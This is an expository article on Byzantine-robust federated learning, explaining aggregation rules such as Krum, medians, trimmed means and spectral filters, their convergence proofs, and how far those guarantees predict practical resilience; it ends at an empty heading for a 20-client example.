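# Convergence Guarantees in Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning and How Well They Predict Practical Resilience

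## Federated training, Byzantine clients and what a convergence guarantee states

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the participants, called clients, which might be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which merges the results into a shared model. The name and the standard algorithm come from a Google paper, *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016). Its motivating examples were phone keyboards and photo apps, where the most useful data also tends to be the most private.

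The server therefore cannot check the messages it receives against the data behind them. McMahan and colleagues listed clients that "never respond or send corrupted updates" among the practical issues outside the scope of their work. Other researchers have since replaced the server's plain averaging with rules that tolerate some bad updates, and they often prove that training with such a rule still converges, meaning that the model settles close to where it should. How useful such a proof is to the operator of a real system depends on exactly what it establishes and which kinds of misbehaving clients it covers.

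### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters. The two digit-recognition networks that McMahan and colleagues trained had about 200,000 and 1.7 million parameters. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are on a set of data, and training changes the parameters until the loss is low. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how quickly the loss rises when that parameter goes up. Moving every parameter against its entry in the gradient lowers the loss, provided the step is short enough.

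In federated training, one such step takes a whole round of communication:

1. The server broadcasts the current parameters to the clients.
2. Each client computes the gradient of the loss on its own data, usually on a small random batch of it.
3. Each client uploads its gradient.
4. The server combines the gradients into one. The function that does this is the aggregation rule, and the default rule is the average.
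5. The server moves the parameters a short distance against the combined gradient, and the next round begins.

Training with one round per step takes a long time when the clients are phones, which upload slowly and typically take part only while charging and on free wi-fi. In federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed, each client takes many steps on its own copy of the model before uploading it. The server then averages the clients' models, giving more weight to clients that hold more examples. In their experiments, this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. The server also picks a random fraction of the clients, called a cohort, for each round. If every client takes one step on all of its data, averaging the models gives the same result as averaging the gradients. The simplest proofs cover the case where each client sends a single gradient and every client takes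 part in every round.

### Byzantine clients

Clients misbehave for dull reasons as well as sinister ones. Pinot and Gupta (2023), in *Introduction to Robust Machine-Learning*, a tutorial, list software bugs, hardware crashes, poisoned or irrelevant data, and machines that an outsider has hacked. Theorists lump all of these together under the word "Byzantine". It comes from distributed computing, where Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, wrote about computers that must agree although some of them are faulty. They told it as a story about generals who have to settle on a common plan although some of them may be traitors. (The generals were Albanian until a colleague of Lamport's pointed out that some Albanians live abroad.)

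The federated version of the Byzantine generals problem is simpler in one respect, because clients communicate only with the server, which the proofs assume is reliable. A malicious client therefore can't send conflicting messages to other clients, as a treacherous general can to other generals. The remaining problem is which messages the server should trust.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, described an attacker that later work has largely kept. Up to f of the n clients are Byzantine and may send any list of numbers, while the honest clients follow the protocol. The attacker knows the server's aggregation rule, sees what every honest client sends, and can coordinate all the Byzantine clients. Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *ProDiGy*, assume the same attacker and call it the strongest one. Their server has no clean data on which to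 test an update, and the only facts it can use are n and f.

The attacker is limited in two ways. The number of Byzantine clients, f, must stay below half of n, because otherwise the server may see two equal groups with no way to tell which is honest, and no method works in general. The set of Byzantine clients also stays fixed throughout training. Most proofs assume this implicitly by using a single set of honest clients for all rounds. *Giskard* (2026), a protocol for private aggregation, states explicitly that the attacker chooses which clients to corrupt before the protocol starts and cannot choose again.

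Assuming an attacker this strong is useful because a proof against it also holds against every weaker attacker within the same limits, such as a phone with a software bug, which does not read other phones' updates.

### How one client moves an average

Suppose a model has one parameter and four clients. Three clients are honest and send gradients of 2, 3 and 4, which average 3. The fourth is Byzantine, and the attacker controlling it wants the server to compute an average of −3, which would move the parameter by the same amount in the opposite direction. The four gradients must then sum to −12. The honest ones sum to 9, so the fourth client sends −21. To produce an average of −100, it would send −409.

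The controller multiplies the target by n and subtracts the sum of the other clients' updates. Blanchard and colleagues proved that this works, with small adjustments, for any weighted sum in which no weight is zero, so weighting clients by dataset size does not prevent it. Adding clients doesn't prevent it either, since with a thousand clients the controller multiplies by 1,000 instead of four. Without seeing the other updates, the controller cannot hit an exact target but can still ruin the model by sending large enough values.

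A server could easily reject −409, but a value like 0 is harder to identify as malicious because an honest client might well have sent it. It still lowers the average from 3 to 2.25.

### Why honest clients disagree

Honest clients send different gradients for two reasons. One is gradient noise. A client that computes its gradient on a small random batch would get a somewhat different result from another batch, and proofs assume that the variance of this error is at most σ². The operator can reduce the noise by using larger batches, since averaging over 64 examples instead of one divides the variance by 64.

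The other reason is heterogeneity, which is systematic. If one hospital treats children and another mostly the elderly, their gradients will point in different directions however large the batches are. Heterogeneity is usually measured as the average squared distance between each honest client's exact gradient and the mean of those gradients. For exact gradients of 2, 3 and 4, that gives (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. The simplest assumption in the literature is that this value never exceeds a fixed number G², whatever the parameters are.

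Both kinds of disagreement make attacks harder to detect. The server cannot easily tell a hostile update from one sent by an honest client with unusual data. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) is an attempt to work out how this difficulty changes during training.

### The form of a guarantee

Ideally, the server would find the parameters that minimize the honest loss, which is the average of the training losses of the honest clients. Byzantine clients are excluded because there is no point in fitting the model to whatever data they claim to hold. For neural networks, no efficient method can find this minimum in general, even without an attacker. Researchers therefore aim for a stationary point, a model at which the gradient of the honest loss is zero. A stationary point may be a local minimum, but it may also lie on a plateau or be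 a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

The proofs also require the loss to be smooth, meaning that the gradient changes by at most a constant L times the distance the parameters move. A gradient measured at one point is then still roughly right a short step away, and a larger L requires shorter steps.

With these pieces in place, most guarantees have the same form. If the assumptions hold and at most f clients are Byzantine, then after T rounds

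average over the rounds of ‖gradient of the honest loss‖² ≤ (a term that shrinks as T grows) + (an error floor)

where ‖·‖² stands for the sum of the squared entries. Some proofs bound this quantity for one selected model instead of the average. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, give one of the simplest examples, for clients that compute exact gradients:

‖gradient of the honest loss‖² ≤ 4LD/T + 4κG²

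Here D is the gap between the initial honest loss and its lowest possible value. The number κ (kappa) bounds how far the aggregation rule's output can be from the average of the honest updates, relative to the spread of those updates. A smaller κ is better.

As an invented example, let L be 10, κ 0.1, G² 1 and D 2.3, which is roughly the gap for a ten-way image classifier that starts at chance accuracy. The floor, 4κG², is then 0.4. The other term is 92/T, which is 0.92 after 100 rounds, 0.09 after 1,000 and 0.009 after 10,000. Training beyond about 1,000 rounds therefore lowers the bound only slightly.

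The shrinking term is larger when the starting model is poor, and an operator can reduce it by spending time and money on more rounds. With exact gradients, the term after T rounds is proportional to 1/T, so halving it takes twice as many rounds. With gradients from random batches, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) obtains a rate of 1/√T, so halving the term takes four times as many.

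Further training cannot remove the error floor, which exists because the server does not know which clients are honest. The floor rises with heterogeneity and with κ, and in the bound that Ruan and colleagues derive for the basic method, gradient noise adds to it. If there are no Byzantine clients and the server takes the plain average, κ is zero and the floor disappears, leaving an ordinary convergence result for training on data spread across clients.

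The left-hand side is the easiest part to misread. It measures the slope of the loss, and a model on a high plateau has a small slope but a large loss. Some proofs rule this out by assuming the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared gradient norm is always at least a fixed multiple of the difference between the current loss and the lowest possible loss, so a small gradient implies a loss near the lowest. The left-hand side is also usually an average over all rounds, and an expected value when batches are random. The last model, which people tend to deploy, could be worse than that average. Some round must have been at least as good as the average, but the server can't identify it by measuring the honest gradient because it doesn't know which clients are honest. The algorithm in *Fixing by Mixing* instead keeps the model from the round in which the combined gradient was shortest.

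In return, the operator gets a bound that holds whatever the f clients send, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. This is the main reason for wanting a proof, since an experiment covers only the attacks that somebody ran. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) still defines resilience in the same terms as *Fixing by Mixing* did three years earlier.

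### Where a guarantee can part from practice

A guarantee of this form can be correct and still mislead about a real system because of its assumptions, the size of its constants, the quantity it bounds, or its attacker model.

The fixed limit G² is a doubtful assumption. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) showed that it can fail even for least-squares regression, one of the simplest learning tasks, because the honest gradients can move further and further apart as the parameters grow. Allouah and colleagues judged that it typically fails in practice too. The value of f is also doubtful, because the operator has to choose it in advance and cannot learn it from the data.

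Large constants can also make a guarantee uninformative. In the invented example the floor was 0.4, so an untrained model with a squared gradient of 0.3 would satisfy the bound before the first round. Similarly, when Allouah and colleagues computed their own bound for a regression task, the predicted error exceeded the loss of the starting model once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine. Training may still go well when the upper bound is this loose, but the proof does not guarantee it.

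The bound applies to the gradient of an average training loss, but users care about a model's accuracy on new data. Two models with equally small gradients can differ considerably in accuracy. Average performance across clients can also be good while the model performs poorly for one client, such as a hospital whose patients differ from those at the others.

The proofs may assume an attacker who is stronger or weaker than a real one. Few real attackers can read every honest update before sending their own, so a system may perform much better than its guarantee suggests. But a real attacker might also register thousands of fake clients that join and leave at will, which Ergisi and colleagues describe as a separate threat, the Sybil attack. Such an attacker may violate both the limit f and the assumption of fixed identities, and then the guarantee does not apply.

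## Proofs for clients with identically distributed data

The first guarantees, from 2017 and 2018, cover the easiest case, in which every client draws its data at random from the same source, so heterogeneity is zero. An honest gradient then equals the true gradient plus gradient noise, where the true gradient is the gradient of the expected loss on new data from the source. Honest gradients therefore cluster around the true gradient, and the server has to estimate the center of that cluster while up to f clients try to mislead it.

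One small example illustrates most of the rules. Five clients train a model with one parameter. Four are honest and send 2, 3, 4 and 6, which average 3.75. The fifth is Byzantine and sends −30, which lowers the average of all five to −3.

### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues wanted the server to pick one of the submitted gradients from where they cluster most densely. An obvious rule is to pick the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two Byzantine clients can defeat this rule together. Suppose a second Byzantine client joins the example, making six clients in all. One attacker sends 1,000 and the other sends 203, which is exactly the average of all six values. The total squared distance is always smallest at the average, so the server picks 203.

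Their own rule, Krum, leaves distant gradients out of the calculation. (They named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire.)

1. For each client, the server finds the n − f − 2 other gradients closest to that client's gradient.
2. It adds up the squared distances to those neighbours. The sum is the client's score.
3. It uses the gradient with the lowest score and discards the rest.

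With five clients and f = 1, each client has two neighbours. The gradients 2, 3, 4 and 6 score 5, 2, 5 and 13, and −30 scores 2,113, so the server uses 3. If the Byzantine client sends 2.1 instead, Krum selects it because it has the lowest score, 0.82. Krum therefore can't guarantee that it selects an honest gradient, only that a Byzantine gradient must be similar to an honest one to be selected.

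Blanchard and colleagues made this precise with a property that they called (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. A rule has the property if its output F meets two conditions whatever the f Byzantine clients send. First, the expected output must point roughly the same way as the true gradient g:

⟨expected F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)·‖g‖² > 0

Here ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product, which is positive when the angle between two vectors is below 90 degrees, and α is an angle below 90 degrees. A short step in the direction opposite such an output lowers the loss on average. Second, the moments of the honest gradients must bound the output's second, third and fourth moments, which rules out rare but enormous steps.

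Krum has this property if n > 2f + 2 and η·σ < ‖g‖, where σ² is the noise variance summed over all parameters and

η² = 2·(n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2))

For 51 clients, 12 of them Byzantine, the bracket is 444 + 5,472 = 5,916. Dividing by 25 and adding 39 gives 275.6, so η² is about 551 and η about 23.5. The true gradient must be about 23.5 times as long as the typical error in one honest client's gradient, which limits that error to about 4% of the true gradient's length. If a single training example gives an error as large as the true gradient, every client needs a batch of at least 552 examples. If the gradient becomes ten times shorter during training and the noise stays the same, the batch must exceed 55,000.

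The constant also gets worse as the number of clients grows. With 510 clients, 120 of them Byzantine (the same fraction), η is about 207. This is odd, because more clients should make the center easier to estimate. The growth comes at least partly from the proof, which adds up the possible errors for all the gradients that Krum might select, although Krum selects only one. Even with 51 clients and no attacker, the formula gives η ≈ 10. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller constant is possible, and *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) still uses the same one, rewritten as an upper limit on the ratio of noise to gradient length.

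If Krum selects a Byzantine gradient, its score is no higher than any honest client's. An honest client's score may include distances to Byzantine neighbours, but it leaves out f + 1 other gradients. Only f clients are Byzantine, so at least one omitted gradient is honest, and it lies at least as far away as every neighbour. The distance to that honest gradient, which depends only on noise, therefore limits every distance in the score. The condition n > 2f + 2 ensures that the selected gradient has at least one honest neighbour, so its score limits how far it can be from the honest gradients.

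Blanchard and colleagues then proved that the true gradient converges to zero, even for non-convex losses such as those of neural networks. They assumed shrinking step sizes, limits on the first four moments of the noise, and a loss that slopes upward far from the origin. They also assumed the noise condition at every setting of the parameters, which cannot hold near a stationary point unless the noise vanishes there too. They acknowledged this and interpreted their theorem as a guarantee that the model reaches a region where the gradient's norm is at most η·σ and the loss is "almost flat". With 51 clients, 12 of them attackers, the squared norm of the gradient in that region can be 551 times the noise variance.

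Krum also wastes data by discarding every gradient but one. MultiKrum, which practitioners generally prefer, averages the several gradients with the lowest scores. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for a slow version that reruns Krum after each selection, but left open the case in which the server scores the gradients only once. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) settled that case nine years later in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, using the robustness coefficient κ, which has replaced (α, f)-resilience as the usual measure.

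### Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two rules that handle each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for that parameter. The trimmed mean drops a fraction β of the values at each end and averages the rest.

In the five-client example, both rules return 3 when the Byzantine client sends −30. If it sends 100 instead, the median is 4 and the trimmed mean, after dropping 2 and 100, is 4.33. Whatever the client sends, the median stays between 3 and 4 and the trimmed mean between 3 and 4.33.

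The theorems describe a different situation from Krum's. Blanchard and colleagues assumed that clients draw fresh data in every round. Here each client holds a fixed set of s examples and computes its gradient on all of them every time, so the total number of examples is N = n·s. The strongest results hold when the expected loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upward everywhere at no less than some fixed rate, like a bowl. Such a loss has a single minimum, and the theorems bound the distance between the trained model and that minimum. After enough rounds the distance is, up to constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the number of parameters,

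- trimmed mean: (f/n)/√s + 1/√(n·s)
- median: (f/n)/√s + 1/√(n·s) + 1/s

The error in one client's gradient has size 1/√s, and the attackers' influence is that error times their share of the clients. The term 1/√(n·s) is the ordinary error from having finite data. With 50 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, and 400 examples each, the three terms are 0.01, 0.007 and 0.0025. With 5,000 clients and the same Byzantine share, the second term falls to 0.0007 but the first stays at 0.01. Adding clients therefore does not reduce the attackers' influence if their share stays the same, but adding data per client does.

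Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can achieve an error rate better than (f/n)/√s + √(d/(n·s)), where d is the number of parameters, however many rounds it uses. Their proof uses the simple task of estimating the mean of normally distributed data. Ignoring factors that depend on d, the trimmed mean matches this limit, and so does the median when each client has at least roughly as many examples as there are clients.

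The extra 1/s in the median's error comes from skewness, meaning lopsidedness. The median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean, even with no attacker and any number of clients. Averaging over more examples makes each client's gradient more symmetric, so the difference shrinks quickly as s grows. The theorem therefore limits both the variance and the skewness of the gradient, and it requires

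f/n + √(d·log(…)/(n − f)) + 0.47·S/√s < 1/2

where S is the limit on skewness and the logarithm contains the amount of data and the size of the parameter space. These conditions are harsh. For a simple regression task, Yin and colleagues derived S = 480, and with that value each client needs more than 207,000 examples even if nobody is Byzantine. The middle term requires more than 4d clients, times the logarithm. For the smaller of the digit-recognition networks that McMahan and colleagues trained, with about 200,000 parameters, that is over 800,000 clients.

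The median can keep working far outside these conditions. Yin and colleagues trained a digit classifier (logistic regression, with about 7,850 parameters) on 40 clients, two of which trained on false labels. Plain averaging reached 76.8% accuracy, against 88.0% without the attack, while the median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%. For a model of that size, the theorem would require more than 31,000 clients. Because the attack was mild, the result does not show that the conditions are unnecessary.

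The trimmed mean's theorem has no minimum number of clients, but it requires sub-exponential gradients, meaning that the probability of a large error falls at least exponentially with its size. The operator must also choose a β of at least f/n, whereas the median needs no estimate of f. The bound on the trimmed mean's error grows in proportion to d.

For non-convex losses, both rules have the weaker guarantee that, in at least one round, the gradient norm is at most √2 times the error above.

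### Geometric median

The geometric median of a set of points is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Because the distances are not squared, each point pulls on the result with the same force however far away it is, so one client cannot gain influence by sending a huge gradient. With one parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median. With several, it can differ a lot from the coordinate-wise median. If three clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model does not change, while the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as the average.

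In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Chen, Su and Xu (2017) have the server split the clients into k groups, average the gradients within each group, and take the geometric median of the k averages. Suppose six clients form three pairs that send (2, 4), (3, 6) and (3, −30), where −30 comes from a Byzantine client. The pair averages are 3, 4.5 and −13.5, and their median is 3, compared with an honest average of 3.6. Averaging first reduces noise, but one Byzantine client can corrupt its whole group's average, so k must be more than 2f. With k = 1 the rule is plain averaging, and with k = n it is the geometric median of all the gradients.

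The proof rests on a simple geometric fact. If all but a fraction a of the points lie within distance r of some centre, and a is below one half, the geometric median lies within C·r of that centre, where

C = 2(1 − a)/(1 − 2a)

The factor C is 3 when a quarter of the points are bad, 6 when 40% are, and 51 when 49% are. Chen and colleagues took the true gradient as the centre and showed that, with high probability, enough group averages lie close to it. They had to show this for every possible setting of the parameters at once, because clients reuse the same examples in each round. The current parameters therefore depend on those examples and on whatever the attackers did with their knowledge of them.

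The resulting guarantee covers strongly convex losses and gradients with thin tails. After a number of rounds proportional to log N, the distance to the minimum is of order √(d·f/N) when f is at least 1. The best possible order without attackers and with all the data in one place is √(d/N), so 12 Byzantine clients increase the bound by a factor of about 3.5. Unusually, the attacker may corrupt a different set of clients in every round, as long as the clients' stored data stay intact. The theorem requires each group to hold more examples than the model has parameters. For 200,000 parameters and 25 groups, that is at least five million examples in total, ignoring constants and logarithms.

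Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning Robust to Byzantine Attacks*, later proved that the geometric median can reach the exact minimum of a strongly convex loss for any Byzantine fraction below one half. The improvement comes from assuming that the noise variance is at most a fixed multiple of the squared gradient, so that the noise disappears at the minimum. This assumption resembles the condition that Blanchard and colleagues could not sustain near a stationary point, and it normally fails when clients use small batches, unless one model fits every example perfectly. In the proof, each aggregation may also multiply the squared distance to the minimum by at least four, so clients must take enough local steps between aggregations to more than offset that increase.

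### Spectral filters

All of these bounds get worse as the model grows. To see why, suppose that 50 clients train a model with 10,000 parameters, and that honest noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each parameter. Five of the clients are Byzantine, and each sends the true gradient plus 1 in every parameter. Each Byzantine gradient is then 100 (the square root of 10,000) away from the true gradient, but a typical honest gradient is about as far away. An error of 1 is also normal for an honest client in any single parameter.

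The coordinate-wise median moves by only about 0.14 in each parameter, but always upwards, and over 10,000 parameters these shifts add up to a distance of 14. With a million parameters the distance would be 140. Krum does worse because the five Byzantine gradients are identical. The distances between them are zero, which gives them the lowest scores, and Krum selects one of them. An honest gradient would also have been 100 away, but in a random direction that changes from round to round, while the attackers can push in the same direction every time.

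*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes the median and trimmed mean as simple, fast and good in low dimensions, but says their error does not scale optimally with the dimension d. Bulyan was designed to remove the same weakness, but does so only under a stronger assumption about the honest gradients.

A spectral filter looks for directions instead of single parameters. In the example, the revealing direction is an equal change in every parameter. Along it, honest gradients differ from the true gradient by about 1 and the Byzantine ones by 100, so the variance along that direction is about 901 when it should be about 1. A common version of the filter works as follows:

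1. The server gives every gradient the same weight.
2. It finds the direction in which the weighted gradients have the largest variance.
3. If that variance is below a threshold, it returns the weighted average and stops.
4. Otherwise it scores each gradient by its squared distance from the average along that direction, lowers the weights in proportion to the scores (the worst gradient drops to zero), and goes back to step 2.

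The filter may miss some Byzantine gradients, but those it misses can shift the average only by a limited amount. If a fraction ε of the gradients sit at distance t from the rest in some direction, they shift the average by ε·t and add about ε(1 − ε)·t² to the variance. To keep the variance below a threshold v², the attackers must keep t below v/√(ε(1 − ε)), so the shift is at most v·√(ε/(1 − ε)). This bound does not depend on the number of parameters, and for ε = 0.1 it equals a third of v.

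*Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning* (Su and Xu, 2018) applied such a filter to federated training. With strongly convex losses, thin tails and f at most n/4, the distance to the minimum is of order √(f/N) + √(d/N). A model usually has far more parameters than there are Byzantine clients, so the second term dominates, and the attack increases the error by at most a constant factor compared with training on clean data.

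The amount of data required still depends on the dimension. The filter works only if honest gradients have a small variance in every direction, and with few clients they do not. In the example, the 45 honest gradients would by chance have a variance of roughly 250 along their widest direction, so a careful attacker could hide at about half the original distance. To rule this out, Su and Xu required N to exceed d² times the eighth power of a logarithm. For 200,000 parameters, that is 40 billion examples multiplied by a logarithmic factor of more than a trillion.

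In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) dropped the assumption of thin tails and assumed only that the variance in each direction is bounded. They proved that no method can then do better than √((f/n)/s + d/(n·s)), and that filters come close to this. This bound depends on the square root of the Byzantine share, so if 4% of clients are Byzantine, they contribute a factor of 0.2, compared with 0.04 in the bounds of Yin and colleagues (2018), which assume thin tails and limited skewness. Under the weaker assumption, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median are worse by a further factor of √d.

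Filters also require much more computation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Zhu and colleagues put the server's work at (f/n)·n²·d³ operations per round, compared with n·d for the median. With 100 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, and 200,000 parameters, a filter needs about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which would take more than two hours per round on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ a second. Faster algorithms exist in theory, and they need close to the same amount of computation as the median. In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues split the model into blocks of 1,000 parameters and filtered each block separately. This makes the computation trivial but loses part of the filter's advantage, because errors in different blocks add up. They estimate that K blocks raise the data requirement by a factor of √K, which is about 14 for 200 blocks. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History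 for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, doubted whether the filter's better estimate of the mean leads to better training at all.

### The guarantees compared

In the table, s is the number of examples per client, N is the total number of examples, and d is the number of parameters. The limits omit constants and logarithms, and those for the median and trimmed mean also omit factors of d.

| Rule | Byzantine clients tolerated | Condition on the noise | Effect of d | Type of loss | Promise in the limit |
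|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | f < (n − 2)/2 | η·σ below the gradient's length (η ≈ 23.5 for n = 51, f = 12) | σ normally grows like √d | Non-convex | Gradient no longer than η·σ |
| Coordinate-wise median | Under half, less a margin for noise and skewness | Limited variance and skewness | Error grows with d; needs over 4d clients | Convex or non-convex | (f/n)/√s + 1/√(n·s) + 1/s |
| Trimmed mean | f/n ≤ β < 1/2 | Thin tails | Error grows in proportion to d | Convex or non-convex | (f/n)/√s + 1/√(n·s) |
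| Geometric median of group averages | Under half | Thin tails | Error grows like √d; each group needs over d examples | Strongly convex | √(d·f/N) |
| Spectral filter (Su and Xu) | f ≤ n/4 | Thin tails | No d in the attack term; needs over d² examples | Strongly convex | √(f/N) + √(d/N) |

The limits measure different things, and Krum's is on the length of the gradient. The limits for the other rules are on the distance to the minimum when the loss is strongly convex, and those for the median and trimmed mean are on the length of the gradient when the loss is non-convex. The last four rows are for clients that use all their data in every round, so the errors in those rows fall as the clients collect more. The error in Krum's row depends on the batch size. None of the rules removes the error entirely while noise remains, and Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule can if it ignores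 what each client sent in earlier rounds.

### Why honest gradients must cluster

Each of these proofs starts from a bound on the distance between honest gradients and the true gradient, and ends with an error that is some multiple of that bound. The proofs use the bound at different steps.

In Krum's proof, the expected squared distance between two honest gradients is 2σ², which larger batches can make as small as needed. If the clients' exact gradients differ, that difference adds to the squared distance, and larger batches do not reduce it. The condition on the average gradient's length must then eventually fail as training shrinks that gradient.

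If more than half the clients are honest, the median lies between two honest values, as does any Byzantine value that survives trimming. This holds for any data, but it is useful only if those honest values are close to the true gradient. The median also needs the honest values to be roughly symmetric around the true gradient, and median-type rules can fail on skewed or two-peaked noise even with no attacker present. The proof for the geometric median requires more than half of the group averages to lie within r of the true gradient. If the groups hold different kinds of data, r stays large however many examples they collect. With such data, the filter fails because a low threshold removes honest clients with unusual data and a high one leaves room for attackers.

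Suppose all five clients in the small example are honest and compute exact gradients. Three hold one kind of data and send 0, and two hold another kind and send 10. The right answer is the average, 4. A server that allows for one Byzantine client gets 3.33 from the trimmed mean. It gets 0 from Krum, from the coordinate-wise median, from the geometric median of the five gradients, and from a filter with a low threshold. Under those four rules, the two clients with the rarer data have no influence on the model.

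## Proofs for clients with different data

When three honest clients sent 0 and two sent 10, four of the five rules returned 0, although the average was 4. Most guarantees from 2023 to 2026 therefore let honest gradients lie anywhere, as long as the server's error is at most a fixed multiple of their spread. A separate assumption limits how large that spread can get during training.

### The robustness coefficient

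The multiple is the robustness coefficient κ, which Allouah and colleagues introduced in *Fixing by Mixing*. Take any n vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any set S of n − f of them, and write x̄ for the average of the vectors in S. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average over S of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²)

for every choice of vectors and every choice of S. One of the possible sets contains exactly the honest clients. The server does not know which one, so the inequality has to hold for all of them. The f vectors outside S can take any value.

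In the earlier example, five clients send 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. If one of the zeros comes from a Byzantine client, the honest updates are 0, 0, 10 and 10, with an average of 5 and a spread of 25. The median returns 0, so its squared error is 25, equal to the spread. The trimmed mean returns 3.33, so its squared error is 2.8, or 0.11 times the spread. The coefficient of each rule is the largest ratio of squared error to spread over all inputs and all choices of S.

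κ can never be zero when f is at least 1. Suppose four clients send 0 and one sends 10. If the 10 is Byzantine, the honest updates have no spread and the rule must return 0. But if one of the zeros is Byzantine, the honest updates are 0, 0, 0 and 10, with an average of 2.5 and a spread of 18.75. The inputs are the same, so the rule still returns 0, and its squared error is 6.25, a third of the spread. The same argument for general n and f shows that no rule has a κ below f/(n − 2f).

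A rule with a finite κ returns the exact average whenever the honest clients send identical updates, and its error shrinks as those updates get closer together. The server does not need to know how far apart they are.

### Limits on the spread

Under G-dissimilarity, the spread of the honest clients' exact gradients is at most a fixed limit G² at all parameter values. The spread is the average squared distance of these gradients from their mean, which is the gradient of the honest loss. Allouah and colleagues give a counterexample from least-squares regression with two honest clients, one parameter θ and one training example per client. The first client's loss is θ²/2, so its gradient is θ. The second client's example has an input of 0, so its loss does not depend on θ and its gradient is 0. The average gradient is θ/2 and the spread is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed limit once θ is large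 enough.

Their replacement, which researchers already used for federated training without attackers, is (G, B)-dissimilarity:

spread of the honest gradients ≤ G² + B²·‖g‖²

In the regression example ‖g‖² is also θ²/4, so the assumption holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

The clients may now disagree strongly when the model is far from a stationary point, where g is large. Near a stationary point, the B² term approaches zero and G² limits the remaining disagreement. If G is zero, every honest client's gradient must be zero wherever the average is zero, which happens when one model suits all of them.

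For convex client losses, Allouah and colleagues gave values of G and B that always suffice if the honest loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with constant μ. G² is twice the average squared length of the clients' gradients at the best model. B² is 2·L_max/μ − 1, where L_max is the largest smoothness constant of any honest client. If L_max is 2.5 times μ, B² is 4, and if it is 10 times μ, B² is 19. The true B may be smaller. No such formula exists for neural networks, so researchers have to estimate G and B from training runs.

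### Deriving the main bound

The full proof for exact gradients is short. Let ℓ be the honest loss, R the server's combined gradient in a given round, and θ and θ′ the parameters before and after that round. The server takes a step of size 1/L, so θ′ = θ − R/L.

Smoothness limits how far the loss can rise above its straight-line prediction:

ℓ(θ′) ≤ ℓ(θ) + ⟨g, θ′ − θ⟩ + (L/2)·‖θ′ − θ‖²

Inserting the step gives

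ℓ(θ′) ≤ ℓ(θ) − (1/L)·⟨g, R⟩ + (1/2L)·‖R‖²

For any two vectors, 2⟨g, R⟩ = ‖g‖² + ‖R‖² − ‖R − g‖². With this substitution the two ‖R‖² terms cancel, which is the reason for choosing 1/L as the step size:

ℓ(θ′) ≤ ℓ(θ) − (1/2L)·(‖g‖² − ‖R − g‖²)

So the honest loss falls in every round where the server's error, R − g, is shorter than the gradient g. The Byzantine clients affect the proof only through this error.

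The two definitions now limit it. Because the rule is (f, κ)-robust, ‖R − g‖² is at most κ times the spread of the honest gradients, and (G, B)-dissimilarity limits the spread. Together they give

‖R − g‖² ≤ κG² + κB²·‖g‖²

Putting this into the previous inequality, multiplying by 2L and collecting the ‖g‖² terms on the left gives, for each round,

(1 − κB²)·‖g‖² ≤ κG² + 2L·(ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ′))

The last step is to average over T rounds. The loss after one round is the loss before the next, so the differences add up to the initial loss minus the final loss. That is at most D, the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible one. If κB² is below 1, dividing by 1 − κB² gives

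average over the rounds of ‖g‖² ≤ κG²/(1 − κB²) + 2LD/((1 − κB²)·T)

The first term is the error floor. With B = 0, the right-hand side becomes κG² + 2LD/T. The earlier version, 4κG² + 4LD/T, has larger constants but applies to one model that the server can identify.

The part of the error that grows with the gradient has a squared length of up to κB²·‖g‖², so the condition κB² < 1 keeps that part shorter than the gradient. If κB² reaches 1, the error can cancel the gradient completely. R is then zero and the model stops moving, however steep the loss is.

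Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, the inequality for one round also limits the loss of the last model. After T rounds that loss exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

κG²/(2μ(1 − κB²)) + D·exp(−(μ/L)(1 − κB²)·T)

The second term falls exponentially, so training needs far fewer rounds. In both versions, a κB² close to 1 slows training and raises the error floor. Allouah and colleagues saw such a slowdown in experiments but left open whether any method can avoid it.

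### An example with 20 clients

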